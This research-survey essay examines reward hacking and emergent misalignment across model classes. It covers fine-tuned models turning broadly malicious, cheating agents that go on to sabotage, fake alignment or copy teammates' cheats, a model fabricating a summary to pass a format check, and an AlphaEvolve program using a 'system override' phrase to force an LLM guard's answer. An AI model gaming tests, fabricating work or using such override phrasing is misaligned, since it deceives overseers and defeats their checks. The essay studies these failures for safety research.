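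How often this happened depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% of answers to 48 they had registered in advance. Another language model judged the answers, and only coherent ones could count as misaligned, so gibberish would not have raised the rate.

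Betley's team also ran two controls. One model was trained on secure answers to the same requests and did not become broadly misaligned. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. It gave almost no misaligned answers. The insecure code alone can't have caused the change, because this model and the misaligned one were both trained on it.

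During fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the examples, as the objective required, and nobody scored its opinions of dictators. The change resembles goal misgeneralization in that training left some behaviour unspecified and the model filled it in badly, but here the behaviour departed much further from the training examples. The CoinRun agents kept running right, as they had in every training level, whereas this model did things that appeared nowhere in its fine-tuning examples.

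*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect without training on code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Removing the model's safety training beforehand made little difference, so the effect isn't just the loss of that training.

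This misalignment can be easy to remove, or at least to hide. In OpenAI's tests, 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues then showed why a good test result may be misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when one question was changed so that the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The control with legitimate requests had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question resembled the requests in the training data, although GPT-4o models hardly ever did.

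### Why human text seems to matter

Pretraining on human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, because predicting what someone will write next depends on who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. On this account, each answer in the fine-tuning data is evidence about what sort of character would give it.

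A simplified calculation shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose that 1% of the characters who might be the assistant are malicious. A malicious character deliberately puts a security flaw in half its answers, and an honest one does so by mistake in 1% of its answers. After one flawed answer, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises from 1% to 34%, and after two it is 96%. But if the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of character would supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1%, which would explain the result of the control. A malicious character would also give malicious answers about money or medicine, which would explain why the change is broad. Fine-tuning does not follow this calculation exactly, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers.

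An evolved program or a lookup table that produced insecure code would have no representations of human characters to draw on.

Some experiments have looked for the characters inside the network. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Nadaf found a similar structure in a smaller model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking a random structure of the same size changed nothing, but blocking this one throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. However, it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the model may have had nothing to generalize from. The original control also failed in this model, which gave misaligned answers at least as often after training on the legitimate requests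 as after training on plain insecure code.

Pretraining text can also affect behaviour directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different collections of text and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of imagined situations. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31%, and adding artificial documents about AI systems behaving well reduced it to 9%. These were multiple-choice answers from fairly small models, but the effect has no equivalent in a chess engine, whose play does not depend on what people write about chess engines.

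In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model acquires an evil character. They report that emergent misalignment is predictable from the training data, that its effects differ from those of a change of persona, and that no single internal direction transfers it from one misaligned model to another. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) could induce misalignment in up to 62% of answers by strengthening single persona features. Fine-tuning on relevant human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did.

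Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a small network on an artificial language instead of human text. Every task in the language had two acceptable kinds of answer. The researchers trained the network to give the first kind everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the second kind in one task on one subject. The second kind spread to other subjects and, more weakly, to other tasks. Neither kind of answer was harmful, because the language had no meaning.

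Emergent misalignment seems to have two parts. First, a narrow change spreads to other situations. This is ordinary generalization, and even a weighted sum can do it, because a weight adjusted in one situation applies in all the others. Second, the change that spreads is malicious, and the malice seems to come from human writing, which contains plenty of it. Only the second part is specific to models pretrained on such text, and today those models are neural networks.

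### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Betley's examples were deliberately bad, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported that ordinary reward hacking could have similar effects. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through specially written training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the company's real coding tasks, where those cheats earned reward. Models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be better aligned than they were.

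Anthropic does not release its models' weights or its training tasks, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried it with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). When the instructions described the cheats, all four models learned to use them, even though the same instructions asked them not to. Wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the models that learned about the cheats only from the special documents, the worst averaged 12.8% across six tests of misalignment. This was mostly because of one test, in which it framed a colleague to advance its own interests 65% of the time. Its average on the other five tests was low.

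Jose and Stastny (2026) got clearer results in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to.

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, by Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov, reports the opposite result. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of programming tasks with flawed scoring. Both models learned to cheat often and also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no wider misalignment on the six tests from Anthropic's study. Both do become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov had not given the models any documents about reward hacking, and suggest that such documents may teach a model to connect cheating with a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have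 been too weak or too narrow to cause wider misalignment.

Networks rewarded for cheating have therefore gone on to commit sabotage in some experiments, but not reliably. Published results may overstate how often this happens, since a commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post mentions several earlier unpublished attempts that failed to produce the effect.

### Gaming scores that nobody trained on

Cheating itself is much more common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) placed models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, a customer-service model was supposed to send each customer a link for rating its performance but could omit it when a customer was angry. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every model they tested gamed the score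 at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones.

The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to its earlier level. Both models in each pair were neural networks, so the increase came from the additional training, not the model class. Part of it may reflect greater ability, because some models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them before this training. The researchers also could not tell whether the models had been rewarded for similar tricks in training. Giving a model more time to reason raised the rate slightly on average but lowered it in some settings.

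Language models can also read about a score that played no part in their training and game it on the first attempt. In a data-entry task, one of the articles that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize was missing. The model read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. GenProg's programs exploited only the tests that had selected them, and it took generations of random edits for evolution to find the trick of deleting the answer files.

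That difference gives some support to Dharna and colleagues' claim that large pretrained models have not removed the older failures and can even "supercharge" them. Their collection, a sequel to the earlier one on digital evolution, draws on the work of more than 100 researchers, and most of its accounts are new and first-hand. It mostly leaves out staged tests, such as those of whether a model will resort to blackmail. Dharna and colleagues also stress that the search that finds exploits can find good ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that some players watching suspected its operator had made a mistake, and the move helped it win the game.

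### Cheating that spreads between agents

Language models increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

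In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence telling the teams that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

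A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

An accepted cheat seems to influence agents both by signalling that the team tolerates cheating and by showing how to do it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

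Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

Evolution also spreads successful tricks, but by copying the candidates that use them. In Vaid's experiments the models' weights never changed, and a trick spread because agents could read it and write their own version. Spreading a trick this way requires a model that can learn from an example within a single task, which none of the evolved programs or exact solvers could do.

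Not every language model copies the cheats it sees. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may depend on the task, because Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Tiny changes that fool a classifier

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They became famous through image-recognition networks, which could mistake one object for another after changes too small for a person to notice, but simpler classifiers have the same weakness.

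A simple image classifier might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, add up the results, and label the picture "horse" if the total is above zero. Suppose half the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel's brightness by 0.01 would typically move the total by only about 0.01, because the changes mostly cancel. If each change instead has the same sign as the pixel's weight, they all raise the total, by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That is a hundred times further than the random changes typically move it, though the picture still looks almost the same.

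A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, can fail for a different reason. If one test is whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5, a change from 0.499 to 0.501 sends the picture down another branch.

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow tested several kinds of classifier, including linear models, decision trees and deep networks. All were vulnerable to adversarial examples, and examples made to fool one kind often fooled another. Adversarial examples are therefore not limited to neural networks. They are errors in a learned score that a search can find, so an optimizer that uses any such classifier as its objective may find them even if no one intends an attack.

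### Models that understand the instruction

Pretraining on human text also gives language models an advantage over every other system described so far, because they can often work out what an instruction is for. GenProg could not infer that a sorting program should keep the numbers it sorts. A synthesis tool can report that no controller satisfies a specification, but it can't detect that the specification doesn't match what the user wants. Claude Opus 5.5 could compare a test with the description of the problem and report that the test was wrong.

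Plain language can therefore reduce gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular exploit, all but one gamed their scores less, and the exception already had a low rate. In the sales task, gaming almost disappeared. Telling models in the data-entry task to skip anything they could not do brought fabricated answers below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. Both instructions worked less well on programming tasks. Designers also have to think of an exploit before they can forbid it, as with Osei's penalty for covering up dirt. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18, though warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

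Framing can even change what a model learns from the same reward. Jose and Stastny told some models during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. These models still learned to cheat almost every time, but they were otherwise about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. In the persona account, this is because cheating with permission is weak evidence about a character's morals. Randløv's bicycle agent did not process language, so an instruction like this could not have changed what it learned from its bonus.

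Jose and Stastny then tried to build the same permission into the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model expressed this view when asked and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents, so its stated opinion was a poor guide to how further training would change it. The added instruction also has limits. Dubiński and colleagues found that after fine-tuning with similar instructions, prompts resembling those instructions could bring the misalignment back.

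A model may also understand the intended goal and game the objective anyway. When Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, copying by gpt-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%, but 81% of gpt-5.6-luna agents still cheated. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. Partway through training, they also added an emphatic instruction never to cheat. Cheating fell briefly, then rose again because the scoring still rewarded it, and the model's reasoning never mentioned the instruction.

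## The same task given to different methods

GenProg and GPT-OSS both found ways to pass programming tests without doing the intended work, but their tests, computing budgets and permissions differed. Comparing such cases can't show how much the neural network mattered. A few studies come closer to isolating its effect because they gave several methods the same task, or at least the same scoring function.

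### Repairing programs

Automated program repair methods all have the same simple objective, to pass a set of tests, and people can check afterwards whether a repair is correct. GenProg's creators had reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked GenProg's patches and those that two other tools, RSRepair and AE, produced for defects from the same set. RSRepair tries random edits instead of evolving them as GenProg does, and AE tries to avoid testing equivalent edits twice.

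For 37 of the 55 defects GenProg had patched, none of the patches gave the right output on the tests. The software that ran the tests had accepted them anyway. Some tests checked only that a program finished without reporting an error, and the script that tested PHP ran on the patched copy of PHP, so a bad patch could break the script. The other 18 defects each had a patch that gave the right output, and GenProg had correctly repaired two of them.

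Qi and colleagues also found that 104 of GenProg's 110 passing patches had the same effect as a single deletion. They therefore built Kali, a tool that can only remove or skip code. It passed the tests for 27 defects and correctly repaired three of them, doing at least as well as the other tools. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, and removing the feature was enough to pass. One such patch removed a faulty check for oversized numbers in an image library and reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code.

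Stronger tests stopped the bad patches but didn't produce good ones. When the researchers reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests, it found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After two more tests, it found none. This was partly because GenProg had few correct repairs to find. Another project's search space contained correct repairs for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could generate only three of those repairs. But GenProg could always have left the program unchanged, which would often have been better than removing a security check. It didn't because the unpatched program failed a test and so scored lower.

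All four tools work by trying edits and running the tests. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (Martinez, Xuan and colleagues, 2018) also tested Nopol, which instead uses a logic solver to construct a condition, such as "only if *x* is positive", that makes the program pass the tests. The researchers ran Nopol on 224 Java bugs alongside jGenProg and jKali, which are Java versions of GenProg and Kali. The three tools produced 84 patches for 47 bugs. The researchers judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and could not decide on the other 12.

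An earlier report on the experiment, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), credits five of the correct patches to jGenProg, five to Nopol and one to jKali. It also explains that all three tools could pass tests by getting rid of code. Nopol could do this by adding a condition that stopped the code from running. The solver's precision did not help when the tests did not cover what the code was for.

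### Repairs by language models

Language models now do much of this work. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined three repair tools built on language models that had attempted SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python projects. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed each problem. Of the patches that passed those tests, 7.8% failed the project's other tests.

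To find subtler errors, Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests that only one of the two patches, the developers' or the tool's, would pass. These tests showed that 29.6% of the tool's passing patches behaved differently from the developers'. A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

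One of the wrong patches resembles Kali's. A mathematics library was rejecting valid points because it misclassified them as having imaginary coordinates. The error appeared only when a certain setting was off, so the patch skipped the check in that case. The library then accepted the valid points, but also points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

| Tool | How it finds patches | Benchmark | Wrong among those that passed |
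|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Evolution | 105 C defects | 16 of 18 defects (89%) |
| RSRepair | Random edits | 24 of the same defects | 8 of 10 defects (80%) |
| AE | Edits, skipping equivalent ones | The same 105 defects | 24 of 27 defects (89%) |
| Kali | Deletions in a fixed order | The same 105 defects | 24 of 27 defects (89%) |
| jGenProg, jKali and Nopol | Evolution, deletion and a logic solver | 224 Java bugs | 61 to 73 of 84 patches (73–87%) |
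| Three language-model tools | Language models that edit code | 500 Python problems | About 11% of patches (estimate) |

The first four rows are the fairest comparison because the defects and tests are largely the same. Evolution, random edits and a fixed list of deletions produced similar proportions of wrong repairs, which suggests that the weak tests mattered more than how each tool searched.

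The network is only one of the things that changed in the last row, so it may not explain all of the large apparent improvement. The language-model tools received a written description of each problem, which told them something about the intended goal. They also wrote their patches without access to the tests that would decide whether they had passed. GenProg searched directly for patches that passed those tests, which made it far more likely to exploit their weaknesses. The language-model tools' tests were also better, because OpenAI had hired 93 developers to filter out unsuitable problems. The standards for correctness differed as well. The table counts a C or Java patch as correct only if it did the same as the developers' repair, while the 11% counts only patches that were certainly wrong.

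One result on the C defects supports the idea that extra information matters. The tool Prophet used a database of human repairs to learn which features good patches tend to have, then used those features to choose which patches to try first. It correctly repaired 14 defects, compared with GenProg's two. Prophet also had more correct repairs to choose from, so the learned features can't explain the whole difference.

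Repairs of security flaws have the same weakness, since a patch can pass the existing tests and leave the flaw in place (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, 2026). *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes this too, and adds that developers increasingly train models on attempts that passed, so a model trained on these false passes learns to write more patches like them. GenProg's bad patches did not make its next search more likely to produce similar ones.

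### Two ways to train the same network

The repair studies vary the method that proposes patches. Another experiment kept the neural network and the reward the same and changed only how the network was trained. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network's weights and moves towards the changes that score well. In each round, they made 30 copies of a language model, altered every copy slightly, and updated the weights as follows:

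*w* ← *w* + α × (1/*N*) × Σ *Z*ₙεₙ

Here *N* is the number of copies, εₙ is the random change made to copy *n*, and *Z*ₙ measures how far that copy's reward was above or below the average. The constant α sets the step size. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, instead has one model write several answers to each question, then makes the answers that score better than the rest more likely.

The task was to make a model with about 7 billion weights answer questions more briefly. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer might be "Red", but any three characters would have earned the maximum reward.

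GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols when it had little or no penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. A larger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies had no such penalty and reached similar rewards, but never produced such strings.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies are less likely to learn exploits because they maximize the average reward of many slightly altered copies of a model. Suppose an exploit scores 1, the intended solution scores 0.8, and copies that can no longer perform either score 0. If a fifth of the copies keep the exploit, it averages 0.2, while an intended solution kept by nine-tenths of them averages 0.72. But if nine-tenths also kept the exploit, it would average 0.9 and be favored. Averaging therefore protects against fragile exploits, but probably not against one as simple as falling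 over, which Sims's creatures used.

The paper also notes that GRPO makes a random choice at every step of an answer, which gives it more chances to find a symbol that fools the reward. It presents these explanations as hypotheses. The experiment covered one model and one task, with four runs per setting, so it shows only that the training method can affect reward hacking when the network and the reward stay the same. The objectives also differed slightly, because averaging over altered copies of the network changes which weights count as good.

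Later papers differ on how well evolution strategies preserve what a model already knows. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticizes the original study for not examining how models deteriorate as training continues. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes a finding that two smaller models forgot much more under evolution strategies than under GRPO. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that evolution strategies moved the weights much further and still generally preserved performance on other tasks. According to *Hyper-ES* (2026), random changes that don't improve the reward can add up and make training unstable in large models. If so, evolution strategies might avoid some exploits on harder tasks only because they search less effectively. This explanation is less likely for the brevity experiment,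 where both methods reached similar rewards.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and searched for better instructions to give it. The search still found ways to exploit faulty rewards, but these appeared in the instructions in plain language, which made them much easier to find and remove than they would have been in billions of weights. Deleting those passages before using the model improved its behaviour and kept the legitimate gains.

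### Evolution guided by a language model

AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind, evolves programs as GenProg does, but its changes are proposed by a language model that is given the better programs found so far. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", where the search exploited flaws in the checking program. For example, a checker might test only certain points to see whether a function is positive, so the function could be negative between them.

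The clearest exploits came from two games in which the evolved programs could question a cheap language model. In one, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a model that had access to it. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but certain question wordings led it to repeat the formula while explaining its answer. The search then favoured programs that extracted the formula quickly. The researchers fixed this by allowing only "yes" or "no" answers and treating any other reply as "yes".

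The other game was a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. Three guards answered questions under different rules about lying, and a program could ask two questions before choosing a door. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. But cheap language models played the guards, and they made mistakes on questions about what they would say if asked something else, so the strategy averaged only $83.

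AlphaEvolve's language model correctly identified the guards as the problem and tried clearer wordings, which raised the average to $94. It then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The winning program told the guard that a system override had suspended its personality and that it must now tell the truth, and it averaged the full $110. The correct solution to the puzzle had already been found, but the faulty scoring ranked it below the manipulation.

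AlphaEvolve evolved ordinary programs, but unlike GenProg, it used a neural network that could identify why a correct answer scored badly and suggest an exploit. The network made the search better at finding exploits, but the evolved programs, not the network, carried them out.

AlphaEvolve also produced a program that did well only on the cases it was scored on. One problem asked for the fewest rectangular tiles that would cover an *n*-by-*n* grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The researchers asked for a program that worked for every *n*, but scored it only when *n* was a perfect square. The program found the best arrangement for all perfect squares but was unreliable for other sizes. As with the coin at the end of the level, the intended solution and a narrower one would have received the same score.

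*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two more exploits, found with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The evolved programs had to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space ran short. One exploit was possible because the scoring program never checked whether the list of items to keep was the permitted length. The researchers fixed this with a one-line check. In the other, a program changed code that was supposed to be locked. The code was marked as locked in the file, but OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, and its standard instructions to the language model did not mention them. EURISKO's heuristics had shown four decades earlier that such locks need to be enforced.

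In an evolutionary search, a program with a falsely high score can also become the parent of most later programs, according to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026). In the paper's system, Vesper, a separate language-model agent reads each program that passes and keeps suspected cheats from becoming parents. This could catch tricks that the score misses, but AlphaEvolve's guards show that a language model used in scoring can itself be fooled.

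### The NetHack Challenge

In a 2021 competition, hand-written programs and neural networks played the same game, NetHack. A player must take a character down through about 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieve an amulet and bring it back, which is called ascending. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organizers ranked entries by how often they ascended and broke ties by median score. No entry ascended, so the median score decided the ranking.

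The top three entries were all hand-written, and the best had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap between the two approaches at more than four times. Even the neural winner, RAPH, was a hybrid in which a trained network handled fighting, while hand-written rules handled exploration and decided when to fight.

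Hambro and colleagues found that many teams pursued points at the expense of getting deeper into the dungeon. RAPH and the third-placed neural entry appeared to keep their characters on the first level. This protected weak characters from dangerous monsters but made starvation more likely, because a character that doesn't explore can run out of food. RAPH and the second-placed hand-written entry also seemed to end some games early once they had enough points. Extra points in a game already above the median don't raise the median, so time was better spent on other games.

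Both kinds of entry therefore gamed the score, though the evidence that entries stayed on the first level comes only from the neural category. RAPH's exploration rules were hand-written, so this restriction probably came from its programmers rather than from anything the network learned. The overall winner was hand-written and did explore, with about one in 20 of its Valkyries, one of the stronger character types, reaching level 10.

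People who write a program by hand do much of the optimizing in their heads. The competition ran for 144 days and received 631 submissions. Entrants could submit a program, see its score, change a rule and try again, much as an evolutionary algorithm does with its candidates. Unlike GenProg, they knew that the organizers wanted a program that could win the game, but they still pursued the score that determined the prizes.

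### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

No study described here changes the model class and nothing else. A better program-repair experiment could give the same bugs to an evolutionary tool, a logic solver and a language model, under these conditions:

- Every tool gets the same tests and can run them during its search. Tools that can read also make a second attempt with a written description of the bug, so that the value of the description can be measured separately. People who don't know which tool wrote a patch judge whether it is correct.
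- Every tool has the same computing budget. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) recommends comparing language-model searches by the amount of text they process, but a logic solver processes none, so cost or processor time would be fairer here. The experiment should also report the cost of training the language model in the first place.
- The researchers compare tools at the same level of success on the tests, as well as at the same cost, because equal budgets don't give equal search power.
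- Every tool can make the same kinds of edit and has the same access to files. A tool that can change the tests has a wider reach than one that can't.

The researchers would also have to compare error rates on the same bugs. Suppose a strong tool passes the tests on 50 bugs and is wrong on 10 of them, while a weak tool passes on 20 and is wrong on three. The weak tool has a lower overall error rate, 15% against 20%. But if the strong tool also passed on those 20 bugs and was wrong on only one, its error rate on them was 5%, and its other nine errors were on bugs where the weak tool didn't pass.

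This experiment would compare ways of finding repairs, but every candidate would be an edit to a program. To compare model classes directly, researchers could use evolution to train a table, a set of rules, a short program and a neural network to do the same job in a simulation. They would stop each search at the same reward, measure how well the trained model served the intended goal, and then change the situation to see whether the model had learned the wrong goal. They would need many runs of each, because a single run might find or miss an exploit by luck.

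The main difficulty is choosing the task. It has to be small enough to learn with a table, but in a small simulation people can usually write a good objective and notice when it fails. Neural networks are most useful on tasks too large for a table, where perhaps no other model class can reach the same reward.

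## Would another kind of model be safer?

People who want to replace neural networks with rules, programs or planners needn't claim that these never pursue the wrong target. They can claim that people would catch and correct more of the failures. That argument has four premises:

- People can see failures more easily in a readable model.
- Once people see a failure, they can fix it.
- Readable models can become capable enough to do the work of neural networks.
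- They stay readable when they do.

Experiments with small models provide evidence about the premises on seeing and fixing problems. The premises about capability and size rest mostly on argument, because nobody has built a readable system that can do what a large language model does.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one group of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the patient's features. This means that, given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the network had an 86% chance of assigning the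 higher risk to the one who died, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

A less accurate program in the same project learned readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that followed the rule would send asthmatic patients home, without the care that had lowered the death rate.

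The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it stored this as a single weight that they could change.

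Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on 14,199 of the patients. It has a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and it adds them up:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of death, and each *f* is a curve or table that a doctor can look at. Suppose a patient's predicted risk would be 10.9% without the asthma term. An asthma term of −0.4 lowers it to 7.6%. Deleting the term brings the prediction back to 10.9%, and a doctor who thinks asthma is dangerous could instead change the term to +0.4, which raises the prediction to 15.4%.

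The real model also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy compared with them.

### What the readable model did not settle

The rules from the 1990s exposed the asthma problem but missed others. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers now believe that the networks had also learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as signs of lower risk. The rule-learning program had no rules about either, and the researchers found the problem only with the newer model. A simple readable model is therefore an incomplete guide to what a more accurate model has learned from the same data.

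Models other than neural networks can also be hard to read. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes a readable model that predicted a lower risk for patients over 100 than for patients 20 years younger. Random forests and XGBoost had learned the same pattern, but it was harder to detect. Both combine many decision trees, and while a person can follow one small tree, they can't follow the combined effect of hundreds.

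People can see a pattern in a model without being able to tell whether it is a mistake. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original pneumonia model is correct for an insurer predicting how many patients will die under normal care. It needs repair only if a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. The asthma curve doesn't show how the model will be used.

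It can also be hard to know what the correction should be. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), the people editing the model removed the effect of asthma and called this conservative, because asthma might actually raise risk. The right number can't be learned from the records, since they mostly show what happens to asthmatic patients who get intensive care, and withholding that care to find out would be unethical. A readable model lets doctors add only the medical knowledge they already have.

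### A shortcut in Pong

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes trained agents that turn the screen into a list of named objects, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose a move with a decision tree. When the researchers read the tree for Pong, they found that the agent positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so its height and the ball's height had a correlation above 99%.

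Ordinary deep networks had the same weakness. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both kinds of agent scored about as badly as random play. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice, had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. Testing the agents in the changed game would have exposed the shortcut even without a readable agent, but the researchers learned which change to try by reading the tree.

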